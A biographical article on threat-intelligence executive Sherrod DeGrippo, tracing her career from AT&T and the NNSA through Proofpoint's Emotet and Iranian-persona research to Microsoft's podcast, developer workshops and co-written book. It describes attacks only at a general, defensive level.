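# Sherrod DeGrippo: a career in threat intelligence, from Proofpoint to Microsoft and Unit 42

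## What threat intelligence is, and DeGrippo's first jobs in security

Sherrod DeGrippo is an American cybersecurity executive who has been vice president of threat intelligence at Unit 42 since mid-2026. Unit 42 is the arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks that studies attackers and helps organisations respond to breaches. Joseph (2026) reported the appointment in Cyber Magazine. DeGrippo came from Microsoft, and before that led threat research at Proofpoint, which sells email security. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Get to know Sherrod DeGrippo*, she runs the global threat intelligence practice and is responsible for its finished reports and services for customers.

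### How threat intelligence works

Threat intelligence is the study of who attacks computer systems, how and why, and the use of that knowledge to advise and protect defenders. The attackers, called threat actors, are people or groups acting for money or for a government. DeGrippo prefers a shorter definition, which she took from a colleague. In an August 2023 podcast interview, Emsisoft's *Threat Intelligence, AI, and Thinking like a Threat Actor, with Sherrod DeGrippo*, she said that the field is about what threat actors do.

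Threat intelligence draws on telemetry, the security data that a company collects from its products, such as records of scanned emails or attempted logins. DeGrippo told the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast in spring 2026 that nobody should listen to a talk about threats without first demanding to know where the data comes from. The advice is sound because each product gives a partial view. A company that filters email sees plenty of lures (the messages and documents that tempt a victim to click, open a file or give up a password) but may see little of what an intruder does afterwards inside the network. She says Microsoft collects signals from about 1.5 billion devices and from cloud services, email, search and web browsers.

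Telemetry is useful only after someone has analysed it. In Freeze's *Humans, Dogs, and Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2019), an interview for the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures, DeGrippo described how a research team works. The researchers look at individual threats as they arrive by email or over a network, download samples of the malware (malicious software) and take them apart to learn how they behave. Once they have enough samples, they may write a detection, a rule or program that recognises a particular attack and blocks it or raises an alert. Or they may write a brief that explains the attack to customers.

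Researchers wait for enough samples because a rule based on one email can miss later attacks or block genuine mail. Suppose an attacker sends a fake invoice with a malicious file attached. A rule based on that email might match only that exact file, so the attacker could evade it by changing a few bytes. A looser rule might block every genuine invoice with a similar subject line. With twenty variants to compare, a researcher can see which features the attacker keeps from one email to the next, perhaps the web address that the file contacts once it runs, and base the rule on those.

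Such an address is an indicator of compromise, a trace that shows an attack took place. Other examples, according to Prisma Cloud, a Palo Alto Networks brand, are the digital fingerprints of malware files and the network addresses of servers that attackers use to control infected machines. Vendors supply these indicators in long lists, called feeds, that a customer's software can read. DeGrippo told Emsisoft that feeds have a bad reputation because many people experience them as a blast of information. A security team has to reconcile the entries from its own systems with those from outside suppliers before it can search for anything, and she thinks many teams find that hard. Executives instead need a written account of trends and of what an attack might cost.

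DeGrippo herself has questioned how much a single company gains from threat intelligence. She told Emsisoft to imagine a home security system that stops every break-in. For an extra fee, the seller will also tell the owner each would-be burglar's height, weight, car and choice of lock picks. People find the offer fascinating, but the information makes the house no safer. It is useful to whoever designs the locks and windows, and by the same reasoning threat intelligence matters most at the companies that build protection. Elsewhere it risks becoming, in her phrase, "really expensive in depth gossip". Her test for a buyer is whether the security team could turn the information into new protections the same day. A team that would need weeks should first build up its ability to use it.

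The analogy holds only if the lock never fails, but real security products miss attacks. A company that knows which groups target its industry can decide what to watch and what to repair first. DeGrippo allowed for this in the same interview, saying that no outside provider will ever know an organisation's workings as well as the organisation does.

A security vendor (a company that sells security products or services to other organisations) sees attacks on all its customers. DeGrippo gave Freeze the example of attackers who emailed retailers in Germany, but only the store managers. A shop that received one of these emails would know only about its own, so someone would have to compare the email of many retailers to spot the pattern. Only then does it make sense to ask why the attackers chose store managers.

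Analysts look at an attacker's motive. Some attackers want money, while state-backed actors, who work for a government or take direction from one, want secrets or the means to disrupt an opponent. DeGrippo told the FBI podcast that she seldom sees the same people do both. She named one exception, RomCom, a group whose members serve their government and commit some crime on the side. A ransomware gang locks up a victim's data and has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy wants to stay unseen for as long as possible. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division and host of the episode, added that governments also place hidden access in critical infrastructure for later use. Even the most capable governments try simple ways in first, to save their best tools.

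Extortion is noisy, but other crime can be quiet. When Emsisoft's hosts asked DeGrippo how she would steal a million dollars in 30 days, she chose invoice fraud, which works only while nobody notices. She would infect the computer of a junior accounts employee at a medium-sized business, get into the system of approved suppliers and send bills from invented companies. She said in IT Brew's *How Microsoft's Threat Intelligence team uses AI to catch threats* that crime is the side of the field she finds most interesting, and she told the FBI podcast that criminals have a creative freedom that people under government orders often lack.

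### Bulletin boards, AT&T and the 2003 breach

Hardly anyone sold threat intelligence when DeGrippo started work. In 2023, she said it had grown into an industry, rather than something just for the public sector, about ten years earlier. Her path into security began with hobbies. In the early 1990s she joined her first bulletin board system, hosted by the skateboarding magazine Thrasher. Users dialled into these systems by telephone to leave messages and exchange files. The biography on her Information Systems Security Association speaker page, *Sherrod DeGrippo*, also lists an amateur radio licence from 1993. In a 2025 Microsoft podcast episode, she recalled choosing the case, motherboard and sound card for her own computer at electronics importers in the Atlanta area when she was about 15.

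DeGrippo says telephone lines, radio and bulletin boards interested her as ways of sending messages. She told IT Brew that networking protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, attracted her for the same reason, and that anyone who wants to enter security should learn them first. She told Freeze that the bulletin boards let her learn without much judgement from others. She said much of her thinking about security came from following the mailing-list arguments between the programmers Darren Reed and Theo de Raadt, and from watching how two free operating systems, FreeBSD and OpenBSD, each chose to build in security controls.

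DeGrippo got her first technology job at 19, in database administration at AT&T, through an advertisement on her college campus. In April 2025 she told the Microsoft podcast that she had worked in technology for 26 years, which would put her start at about 1999. From AT&T she moved to a commercial internet provider, where she kept the servers running as a system administrator. The ISSA biography doesn't name her college or mention a degree, though it lists a good deal of professional training.

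In 2003, intruders broke into the website of one of the provider's customers. The provider may have had no security specialist on call, and DeGrippo remembers deciding to take on the case herself. It was her first incident response, the work of finding out how attackers got in, removing them and repairing the damage. The customer had installed a vulnerable version of phpBB, software for running web forums. The attackers had used it to cover the site with animated images and sound files that played automatically, which she described to Freeze as "quite the sensory experience". She called the case easy and fun. She mentioned no theft or demand for money, so the attack fits neither crime for profit nor espionage, and the intruders seem to have wanted attention.

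DeGrippo remembers them as a group in Turkey that used the name Hacking Team. The Italian spyware company of the same name is a different organisation, although David Vincenzetti co-founded it in Milan that same year, 2003, according to The Daily Dot.

### The National Nuclear Security Administration

DeGrippo went from a defaced web forum to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Congress created the agency in 2000, as MeriTalk reported, and its duties include keeping the US nuclear stockpile safe, secure and effective and reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

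DeGrippo's later biographies give the post as senior network security analyst. She told Freeze that the task was to protect the technology behind the stockpile. She helped NNSA sites and the national laboratories improve their security, explained the threats they might face, and monitored activity on their networks. The job also taught her about counterintelligence, the effort to detect and thwart foreign spies, as it applies to computer systems. ISSA's page lists an Energy Department course on that subject, training in digital forensics and attackers' techniques, and a former "Top Secret or 'Q' clearance", which is permission to handle highly sensitive government information.

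In NNSA's *Veterans Day Spotlight, Man Chun Chan, Information Management* (2024), an analyst describes such work two decades later. He sends monthly reports on software weaknesses to "subscriber sites", which he also calls customers. If the agency worked in a similar way in DeGrippo's day, she had joined a central team that served many separate organisations before she worked for a vendor.

DeGrippo appears to have started at the agency between 2003 and 2005, though when she left is less clear. She told the FBI podcast that she was 22 or 23 at the agency. She was 19 in about 1999, which would make that 2002 or 2003, but the phpBB case came before the move and rules out anything before 2003. Emsisoft's 2023 biography credits her with 19 years in cybersecurity, and RVAsec, a security conference, credits her with 21 in its biography for her 2026 keynote. Those figures point to a start in 2004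 or 2005.

Staff at the agency had to qualify in the use of fire extinguishers. Every quarter, someone lit a fire in a steel tub in the car park, and ten or fifteen people took turns putting it out. DeGrippo had never held an extinguisher before. She told Leatherman this story to argue that companies should rehearse a ransomware attack with their finance chief in the room, because the first time is frightening and it is better to go through it before a real attack.

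### LURHQ, Secureworks, Symantec and Nexum

After working in government, DeGrippo worked for several security vendors, which she listed for Freeze as LURHQ, Secureworks, Symantec and Nexum, followed by Proofpoint. She was a senior security consultant at Secureworks and a senior solutions engineer at Symantec, a title that usually means a technical specialist who fits a product to a customer's needs. The shorter biographies omit LURHQ, and Freeze doesn't give her title there. Much of her work was in customers' own systems. It included consulting and managed services, in which the vendor runs part of a client's security for a fee. According to ISSA's biography, she also worked with clients both before and after the sale for large managed security providers.

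Sources disagree about what DeGrippo led at Nexum. The FBI, Emsisoft and RVAsec say she led "Red Team Services". A red team attacks a client's systems with permission, to find weak points before a real attacker does. Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers* page lists her as the leader of "Security Business Services", which sounds broader and more commercial. The difference does not look like a later correction, because the Eventible and Emsisoft biographies both count 19 years of experience and so probably date from about the same time. She may have held both titles, or one department may have had two names.

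The exact dates of these jobs are hard to establish. In September 2019 DeGrippo told Freeze that she had worked remotely for about 11 years and led remote teams for about seven, so she began working remotely around 2008 and leading remote teams around 2012. An undated Sessionize profile, *Sherrod DeGrippo*, lists six years at Proofpoint and more than seventeen in information security. If her security career began in 2004 or 2005, she joined Proofpoint in about 2015 or 2016 and worked for the four earlier vendors during roughly the decade before.

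ISSA's biography also mentions more than eight years in a successful business, without naming it or saying how it overlapped with her employment. In May 2010 she completed FastTrac, a Kauffman Foundation course for founders of new companies. She also took short classes in social media, content strategy and branding. Such classes are unusual for malware researchers, but they suit someone who later spoke publicly for a research team.

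DeGrippo stays with vendors mainly because of their reach. She told Freeze that a vendor's staff see many different networks and can apply what they learn "to protect hundreds or thousands of organizations all at once". An analyst at a single company who works out how to stop an attack protects that company, while at a vendor the same analyst's detection goes to every customer who uses the product. Mistakes spread too, since a bad rule can block legitimate email at a thousand companies, but careful testing is a better response to that risk than writing rules for only one employer.

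She also likes the focus of a security vendor, where, she said, the whole company exists to protect customers and nothing else competes for attention. That described Proofpoint, where she was working at the time. It fits Microsoft, her next employer, much less well because most of Microsoft's business lies outside security, though her argument about reach fits Microsoft better than any of her earlier employers.

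## Leading threat research at Proofpoint

DeGrippo joined Proofpoint in about 2015 or 2016, after working for four other vendors. She was senior director of threat research and detection when Freeze interviewed her in September 2019. BusinessLIVE's *Flirty aerobics instructor believed to be part of Iranian hacking group*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, still gave her that title on 28 July 2021. Proofpoint's *Sherrod DeGrippo Named PR Spokesperson of the Year*, which appears to date from 16 November 2021, calls her vice president, so she was probably promoted between those dates.

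Both titles include the word "detection". A missed detection puts malicious email in customers' inboxes, whereas an analyst who misjudges a trend can correct the mistake in the next report. In February 2021 DeGrippo told Threatpost, a security news site, that one malware family had kept her awake at night wondering whether its operators would have changed their techniques by morning.

### The team and its customers

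According to Palo Alto Networks, the team consisted of threat researchers, intelligence analysts and malware reverse engineers, who take malicious programs apart to work out what they do. Team members lived in time zones from Europe to the US West Coast, and some had worked with DeGrippo at the National Nuclear Security Administration. She told Freeze that she was usually in eight to ten video meetings a day and tried to start early for the Europeans or finish late for the Californians, but not both. The spread of time zones suited a team that, according to ISSA's biography, was on duty around the clock and released several security updates a day.

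She also hired interns and new graduates. They lacked years of experience, so she looked for people who had already investigated something on their own, such as botnets (networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely).

Proofpoint had more than 6,400 enterprise customers in 2019, and their email supplied the team's telemetry. DeGrippo said looking through it for trends was one of her favourite parts of the job. She would notice attacks on an industry, then on a region, then on particular people.

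### From one email to a published brief

A case from the Proofpoint team's March 2020 *Coronavirus Threat Landscape Update* illustrates the method. On 10 March, Canadians received emails from senders posing as the Public Health Agency of Canada. The emails were addressed to "parents and guardians" and linked to a compressed Word document. The document contained macros, small programs that run once the reader allows them. The researchers established that these macros would download Ursnif, a banking trojan, which is malware that criminals use to steal from bank accounts.

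The researchers learned each step the attack depended on by following it to its end. A defender could block the email, the link, the document or the malware, so an attacker who changed only one of them might still be detected through another.

The researchers compared the campaign with earlier ones and attributed it to a group they called TA564. (Proofpoint labels the threat actors it tracks with the letters TA and a number.) TA564 usually attacked Canadians with fake delivery notices from Canada Post or DHL, so the group had kept the same targets and malware but changed the story in the email. Proofpoint's brief summarised the key points in a sentence, described the lure and the malware, and named the group. It ended with a table of indicators of compromise, including a web address that had led to Ursnif on 10 March. Any organisation could search its records for that address, whether or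 not it was a Proofpoint customer.

DeGrippo was especially curious about how attackers chose their targets. She told Freeze about a threat actor that hid data inside an ordinary-looking picture, a technique called steganography. The picture showed the Super Mario brothers, and her team saw it only in Italy. In campaigns against Japan, the same actor used the logos of Supreme and other clothing brands.

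Attackers can hide data equally well in any picture, so these attackers had no obvious technical reason to change theirs. They may have planned each campaign for a national audience, or used the pictures to keep their campaigns apart. DeGrippo didn't say which. A rule that recognised the Mario picture would have missed the Japanese campaign.

She did not explain why the attackers targeted German store managers either. One plausible reason is that store managers are easier to reach than head office, because they often deal with email from strangers, and still useful to attackers, because they have access to the retailer's systems.

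### Coronavirus lures and ransomware

DeGrippo led this research and explained it to the press, while her researchers usually signed the technical reports. In Proofpoint's blog listing for June and July 2021, her name appears only in the headline of a post about her.

Some of the team's most widely reported figures concerned the pandemic. Proofpoint began tracking coronavirus lures on 29 January 2020. By about the end of March, it had counted more than 500,000 messages, 300,000 malicious web addresses and 200,000 malicious attachments across more than 170 campaigns. The IACP Cyber Center, a police chiefs' resource on cybercrime, reported that DeGrippo called this the largest gathering of attack types around one theme in a long time, and possibly ever. Proofpoint estimated that four-fifths of all threats used the virus as a theme, according to *80% of cyber threat landscape uses COVID-19 as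 leverage* (Forrester, 2020).

That estimate covers the subject of the attacks, and little can be inferred from it about their number. TA564 would have added to it just by switching the subject of its attacks from parcels to public health. The "threat landscape" was also limited to what Proofpoint could see, which was mostly email.

In June 2021 DeGrippo described a slower change in how ransomware reaches its victims. Criminals used to attach it directly to emails. Proofpoint says these attacks peaked at a million a day in 2017, during an outbreak of ransomware called Locky. The damage often stopped at one computer, which the IT department could wipe and restore from a backup. From 2018, ransomware gangs increasingly relied on other criminals for access to victims' computers. Those criminals emailed a downloader, a small program that quietly installs further malware, and the gang could then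 choose how to use that access.

Proofpoint counted almost 300 downloader campaigns in six months, totalling nearly six million messages. It was tracking ten threat actors that sold or supplied access this way. A minor-looking infection might therefore be the first stage of a ransomware attack, so stopping the downloader mattered more to defenders than recognising the ransomware.

### Emotet's takedown and return

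Emotet, the malware that had kept DeGrippo awake, was one of the most prolific of these delivery services between 2018 and 2020. It dated from 2014, and its operators, a group Proofpoint calls TA542, used it to turn Windows computers into a botnet that spread other malware. By January 2021 it had infected more than 1.6 million computers and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, according to US Justice Department figures in Cybersecurity Dive. That month, authorities from eight countries, including Ukraine, the Netherlands and the United States, took control of its infrastructure, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced.

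DeGrippo was cautious at first, telling SC Media that it was hard to say what the operation would achieve because earlier ones had had mixed results. A week later she was much more hopeful. Her team had seen no new Emotet email, and police had released video of a raid in Ukraine showing computers, cash and precious metal bars. She told Threatpost that a comeback would involve so much work and risk that it might not be worth it to the operators. "I hope this doesn't come back to bite me," she added.

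*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021), written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recorded that new Emotet emails with Word and Excel attachments appeared on 15 November 2021.

In the same Threatpost interview, DeGrippo had explained why such operations fail. TrickBot, another botnet, had returned within about three weeks of a takedown in autumn 2020 because, she said, the operation had hit the network but left its authors alone, and several groups shared the malware. After Emotet's return, she told Cybersecurity Dive that the January operation had also targeted infrastructure and had not included arrests. Her reasoning about TrickBot was sound, but she had expected publicity and the fear of arrest to deter whoever remained free. A week without email was also thin evidence, because Emotet's operators took breaks anyway.

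One of those breaks lasted from 4 to 19 April 2022. By then some Emotet campaigns ran to more than a million messages, according to a Proofpoint release that Zawya carried. While the mass mailings were paused, Proofpoint noticed a much smaller set of emails with one-word subjects such as "Salary". They linked to Excel add-in files, a format Emotet did not normally use, on Microsoft's storage service, OneDrive. DeGrippo said the group was probably testing new methods on a small scale before using them widely. Proofpoint suggested the group was doing this because Microsoft was making it harder to attack people through macros, which Emotet had depended on.

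Emotet disappeared again in July 2022 and returned in early November, sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day, according to Proofpoint's *A Comprehensive Look at Emotet’s Fall 2022 Return*. The earlier takedown had given defenders a ten-month break. DeGrippo had allowed for such a return when she told Threatpost that "law enforcement is not security". She thought the police should save such operations for the largest criminal networks, and everyone else had to keep up their defences.

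### The aerobics instructor from Liverpool

DeGrippo's team also studied government hackers. In July 2021 it exposed an operation by TA456, a group it considered aligned with the Iranian state. The group had invented Marcella "Marcy" Flores, an aerobics instructor in Liverpool. Proofpoint's *I Knew You Were Trouble* dates her earliest public Facebook profile picture to May 2018. By late 2019 she was in contact on social media with an employee of a small subsidiary of an aerospace defence contractor. From at least November 2020 she sent the employee friendly messages, photographs and a flirtatious video, all harmless.

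The attack came in early June 2021, when Marcy emailed a link to a "diet survey" that drew on their earlier conversations. The survey was an Excel file whose macros would have installed a program that Proofpoint named LEMPO, but Proofpoint's software blocked the download. LEMPO was designed to start each time the user logged in. It would list the computer's software, antivirus products and network connections, and search files for the words "user", "pass" and "vpn". It would then email the results to an account the attackers controlled and delete its own records.

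The employee was a supply chain manager. Proofpoint thought the group might be using small suppliers to reach larger contractors that shared a network with them, and stolen remote-access passwords would have helped it do that. DeGrippo told Bloomberg that TA456 could wait months or years after first contact before trying to deliver malware. The group put far more effort into this one person than Emotet put into each recipient of its million-message campaigns, and Proofpoint reported no sign that it used AI for any of the work.

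The attribution to Iran was based on LEMPO's resemblance to the group's earlier malware and on Facebook's earlier linking of part of the group's activity to an Iranian IT company with ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Facebook removed the Flores account on 15 July 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later used the incident as a case study in Iranian deception.

DeGrippo also commented on TA453, a second Iranian group, which used several invented people to deceive one target. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Iranian Hackers*, she advised researchers who study the Middle East or nuclear security to check a journalist's email address against the publication's website.

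### People as the main target

Emotet's operators and the people behind Marcy Flores had different goals, but both needed someone to open a file and allow it to run. In 2019, DeGrippo told Freeze that threat actors attack people "far more than they're attacking systems". In the Proofpoint podcast episode *Why All Threats Are Not Created Equal*, she discussed how attackers move from one identity to another inside an organisation, deciding whose account to take over and whom to impersonate next.

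Her advice to ask where data comes from applies to this claim, because Proofpoint's data came mostly from email, which is nearly always addressed to a person. A company that monitored servers would see more attacks on unpatched software. Proofpoint also had a commercial reason to favour the claim, since its standard description of itself calls people an organisation's greatest assets and biggest risks. DeGrippo did acknowledge other routes, mentioning software flaws and remote-access systems in her 2021 comments on ransomware. The claim is well supported for email attacks, but her evidence from Proofpoint can't show how far it holds for other kinds.

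She therefore argued that security staff should have empathy for users. She told Freeze that they should look at protection from the users' side and choose measures that work with the least pain. She thought it was a mistake to blame the person who clicked. "You shouldn't," she told Threatpost of clicking on a bad link, "But maybe they shouldn't do crime either." The argument against blame is defensive as well as moral, because an employee who expects a reprimand has a reason to keep quiet about a click, and the security team needs to hear about it quickly when a downloader is running.

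### Press work and two awards

DeGrippo became a regular press source partly because Proofpoint organised its research around the news. By Proofpoint's count, she spoke to more than 90 media outlets in 2020, and over 850 articles in ten countries quoted her. She and the company's public relations team released findings when coverage of a subject peaked. They also gave reporters early access if they agreed not to publish before a set time.

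The dates of DeGrippo's comments show how closely she followed events. *Articles and Comments By Sherrod DeGrippo*, a list on the site Information Security Buzz, includes an entry from 4 October 2020 on malicious emails that imitated Democratic appeals for election volunteers. Four days later she commented on a campaign that exploited President Trump's Covid-19 illness. Attackers were using the headlines as lures, so reporters already covering the election or the pandemic had a reason to call her. Commenting on these threats also served Proofpoint's marketing, and it favoured threats that matched the news over less topical ones that might have done more damage.

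The trade publication PRNEWS named her PR Spokesperson of the Year at the 2021 Platinum PR Awards for this work. The award was open to all industries, although SANS, a security training organisation, calls it "Cybersecurity PR Spokesperson of the Year" in its biography of her. The prize was for communication, and Proofpoint credited the researchers' findings as her material in its announcement.

Her biographies from SANS and Palo Alto Networks also list her as Cybersecurity Woman of the Year for 2022, but don't give a category. The organisers invited nominations in nine categories, including leader, influencer and hacker of the year, and none was called simply "Cybersecurity Woman of the Year". The United Cybersecurity Alliance gives the awards, according to Security Magazine. Judges chose three finalists in each category, and the public then voted for a week in July, according to CSWY Awards'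 *Cybersecurity Woman of the Year 2022*. The winners were due to be announced in Las Vegas on 9 August.

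## Microsoft's public voice on threats: the job, the podcast and the book

DeGrippo was still speaking for Proofpoint in spring 2022 but moved to Microsoft sometime in the next eighteen months. In October 2023, the podcast network N2K (2023) announced her new programme and gave her title as director of threat intelligence strategy at Microsoft.

### From producing intelligence to using it

At Proofpoint, DeGrippo's team took malware apart and wrote the detections that blocked it. At Microsoft, other people did that work and she put their findings to use. She told IT Brew in March 2024 that she had to know what attackers were doing and what intelligence the company had or still needed, then use it "in as many directions as we can". She and her team made sure businesses, governments, non-profit organisations and other security researchers had the patches, code or intelligence they needed. She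 was then working mainly with the teams whose research fed Copilot for Security, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff.

DeGrippo told the FBI podcast that every day she sits in with one of the analyst teams, which follow China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or crime, and asks what the attackers are doing and what they might do next. The answers help Microsoft decide which security controls to strengthen and what to tell customers.

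Microsoft can also disrupt attackers directly, using what DeGrippo calls levers or "hammers". It can block an attack in its own products, and its Digital Crimes Unit refers cases for prosecution. When she asked how the unit picks cases, its staff said that analysts come and argue that a target is big enough to be worth the effort. One such target was Lumma Stealer, password-stealing malware that criminals could rent for roughly $250 a month. By her account, it had infected almost 400,000 Windows computers in about 60 days, and the operation against it seized some 2,300 web domains.

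After the Emotet takedown, DeGrippo wanted police to save such operations for the largest criminal networks. Her employer, Microsoft, now helps carry out takedowns, and she takes a more hopeful view of them. She still expects malware to come back, but she told the FBI podcast that Microsoft would take it down again, and faster each time.

The order of her later titles is unclear. She was director in November 2024, when Microsoft's Ignite conference billed her that way, and her publisher's author page still listed her as director in 2026. The 2026 conference biography from RVAsec lists her as director and then as deputy chief information security officer (CISO, the executive responsible for an organisation's security) for Microsoft's Customer Security Management Office. In spring 2026 Leatherman introduced her as deputy CISO and general manager for customer security, but the FBI's summary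 of the same episode gives her title as general manager of global threat intelligence. Palo Alto Networks mentions only that last title. She probably held the deputy CISO and general manager posts together or in quick succession.

### Where the data comes from

DeGrippo's rule about asking where data comes from is partly a joke, but she followed it on the FBI podcast, starting with Microsoft's 1.5 billion devices. Leatherman said the company processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. According to *Threat-Driven Software Development* (Howard, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), which DeGrippo co-wrote, Microsoft uses that data and other research to track more than 1,500 threat groups, including over 600 that are state-backed and about 300 that are criminal.

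Proofpoint saw mostly email, while Microsoft can also see the login that follows an email and the program that then runs on the computer. It still sees most where customers use its products, and much less of a company that runs Linux servers and buys its security software elsewhere. A signal may be an ordinary login or a harmless email, so the 100 trillion figure measures how much Microsoft collects, not how many attacks there are.

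### The podcast

Microsoft (2023) released a trailer for the *Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* on 5 October 2023, and a new episode has followed roughly every two weeks. By about June 2026 the series had 71 episodes, most of them between 32 and 44 minutes long, according to its Play Podcasts listing.

DeGrippo opens the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast by offering to guide listeners through "the back alleys of the threat landscape". She then interviews the people who did the research, usually Microsoft analysts. She told N2K that she wanted to show how threat intelligence gets made, and that meeting the people on the front lines was one of her favourite parts. The first guests from outside the company appeared in the nineteenth episode, *Andrew Morris and Lauren Proehl on Infosec* (2024), and DeGrippo told listeners she was terrified.

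Many episodes focus on a particular group or piece of malware. One covered Grandoreiro, a banking trojan that Microsoft said had spread from Latin America to the United States and Britain. Another, in November 2025, covered the "Payroll Pirates", who broke into university payroll systems to divert staff salaries. A written report can convey much of this information as well or better, since a defender can copy a malicious address more easily from a page than from a recording.

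The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast adds more when a guest explains how an attack works on people. In the episode *Punching Miscreants with Jack Mott*, DeGrippo and Mott, a senior security researcher, watched a violent clip from *Heat*, which she calls her favourite hacker film although it has almost no hacking. Robert De Niro's character pretends to be from security, and she asked Mott to assess his social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. Criminals can keep using a trick like this for decades, whereas the addresses and files in a report on a phishing campaign may be out of date within days.

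She also interviewed Andres Freund and Thomas Roccia for the episode *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*. Freund had discovered a backdoor in XZ, a free compression tool used on many Linux systems. He could explain first-hand what had made him suspicious, which is more useful to anyone hoping to catch a similar backdoor than a written warning about which versions to remove.

A host who interviews colleagues on their employer's podcast has little reason to press them about flaws in the company's products.

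### Conferences and a liking for criminals

DeGrippo often speaks at RSA Conference and Black Hat, two of the industry's biggest gatherings, and at SleuthCon, a smaller cybercrime conference whose board she sits on. In 2025 she took the podcast to RSA and Black Hat. At RSA she hosted a panel with Jeremy Dallman of Microsoft Threat Intelligence and Steven Masada of the Digital Crimes Unit. According to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *A Peek Inside Microsoft’s Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025), they discussed attackers' psychology and how Microsoft uses law and technology against them. At Black Hat she recorded short interviews on the pace of ransomware, social engineering and how researchers should disclose the flaws they find.

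SleuthCon suits her preference for studying criminals rather than spies. In The BlueHat Podcast's *Sherrod DeGrippo on Why She Loves Cyber Crime*, she singled out criminals who use social engineering. She told IT Brew she was fascinated by SIM swapping, a favourite method of the group Octo Tempest, also known as Scattered Spider. In SIM swapping, an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, and then receives the victim's calls and login codes.

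She is just as interested in how criminals do business. In *Spiral Now, Not Later*, an interview for the security company podcast The Segment, she described a threat actor that Microsoft calls Storm-1101, which sells a kit called Naked Pages for building fake login pages that sit between the victim and the real site. When the victim types in a password and a one-time code, the fake page passes both to the real site, and the attacker is logged in too. Storm-1101 offers live customer service, discounts for existing customers and a new year special. DeGrippo thinks some attack techniques become popular because their sellers are better at marketing. If so, a sudden rise in one kind of attack may have more to do with a good sales offer than with any technical advance.

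According to The BlueHat Podcast, DeGrippo explained in her interview why understanding a threat actor's psychology is essential to designing detections. Yet she told The Segment that "we never know the truth of a threat actor's heart". Someone running an online scam may be greedy, supporting a family, or a trafficking victim afraid for their life. The two views are compatible if psychology means habits and incentives. A defender can predict that Storm-1101's customers will use whatever is for sale without knowing why any of them turned to crime.

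### Operation Winter SHIELD

In February 2026 DeGrippo wrote a post backing Operation Winter SHIELD, a nine-week FBI campaign to get organisations to implement ten basic security measures. Microsoft's *The security implementation gap* (2026) argues that most successful attacks don't require new techniques, because stolen passwords still work, old login methods that lack modern protections are still switched on, and companies keep running systems whose makers no longer fix them. Security leaders know about these weaknesses, and DeGrippo wrote that "this is not a knowledge problem" but one of execution.

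She blamed the conditions defenders work in: too few people, competing priorities, and a mix of devices, applications and cloud services that nobody designed to fit together. A rule that is simple to apply on one system becomes hard to apply on thousands. As an example, she told the FBI podcast that most large companies have already moved whatever they easily could to the cloud, so the systems left in their own buildings tend to be the oldest and hardest to protect.

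In her interview with The Segment, she had been less forgiving. Asked whether organisations take the basics seriously enough, she said too few were anxious enough, and that the industry found the basics boring and was distracted by "shiny toys". Both explanations can be true of different companies, but a complacent company needs to be alarmed, whereas one that is already worried but has no staff needs help.

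Leatherman opened the FBI episode by saying that 97% of identity attacks, which try to take over someone's account, are password guessing. Attackers either try a few common passwords on many accounts (password spraying) or many passwords on one account (brute force). Leatherman gave no source for the figure, and DeGrippo's post does not include it.

By her own rule, a listener should ask what was counted. If the figure counts attempts, automated guessing will dominate it, because a program can make millions of guesses while a skilled intruder steals one password. The figure would then show that guessing is common, but not that it causes 97% of break-ins. Leatherman's other figure, that at least one of the ten measures was implicated in 99.9% of the incidents the FBI responds to, is more relevant to the campaign. That test is still easy to meet, since one lapse among the ten is enough.

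DeGrippo's remedy is to make products secure by default, so that defenders have fewer decisions to make under pressure. Her example was Microsoft's Baseline Security Mode, which blocks outdated login methods and requires administrators to use phishing-resistant login. The post promotes a Microsoft feature, but by her argument Microsoft is also partly responsible when customers struggle to switch on a protection, because it could have shipped the protection switched on.

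The best evidence for her remedy comes from her own career. When The Segment's host asked whether defenders had ever forced attackers to give up a technique, she cited malicious documents that used macros, which Microsoft had turned off. Turning them off did not stop Emotet's operators, who returned in November 2022, but it protected even customers who had never heard of Emotet.

DeGrippo wants executives to settle in advance whether they would pay a ransom and who would decide, which no vendor can do for them. She estimates that about half of organisations have a proper response plan. She is sceptical of laws against paying ransoms, because a company facing ruin would weigh the fine against the cost of staying shut.

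### Teaching developers

In DeGrippo's burglar analogy, threat intelligence is most useful to the people who design the locks. At Microsoft, she created a day-long workshop for software developers, the lock designers in this analogy. She worked on it with the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. About 600 developers had attended by spring 2026.

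She takes developers through real breaches, showing what a developer did and how the attacker used it. Common examples are apps with more permissions than they need and demo accounts that nobody deleted. An attacker may get in through one of these accounts unnoticed because nobody is using it. In one session, the developers didn't know what she meant by "indicators", so she stopped to explain the term.

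DeGrippo says the workshops have changed how developers work, but she gave no measurements on the FBI podcast. A useful check would be whether the 600 attendees now leave fewer unused accounts behind than colleagues who have not attended.

The book makes a similar case to a wider audience. Microsoft Press published *Threat-Driven Software Development* on 22 June 2026, around the time she left the company. Her co-authors, Michael Howard, Lee Holmes and Shawn Hernan, specialize in software security. Howard and colleagues argue that most books on the subject teach secure design with only a vague warning that bad things might happen, which leaves developers with an enormous list of precautions and little idea which matter most. They propose starting from what attackers do and focusing effort there.

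They illustrate the point with a crash test between a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air and a 2009 Malibu. The heavy steel Bel Air collapses around the driver, while the Malibu's crumple zones absorb the impact. Similarly, a company that only adds firewalls may fare worse than one that expects a break-in and limits how far the intruder can get. The book calls the systems an intruder must cross "terrain", and recommends shrinking it, slowing movement across it and setting alarms and traps. DeGrippo used the same image on the FBI podcast, saying that developers build either the high ground or the mud that defenders will have to fight on.

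In *Threat Driven Software Development*, a post on his own site, Holmes says the book fills a gap in advice on running online services: how to manage keys and identities, protect the systems that build software, and keep test systems separate from live ones.

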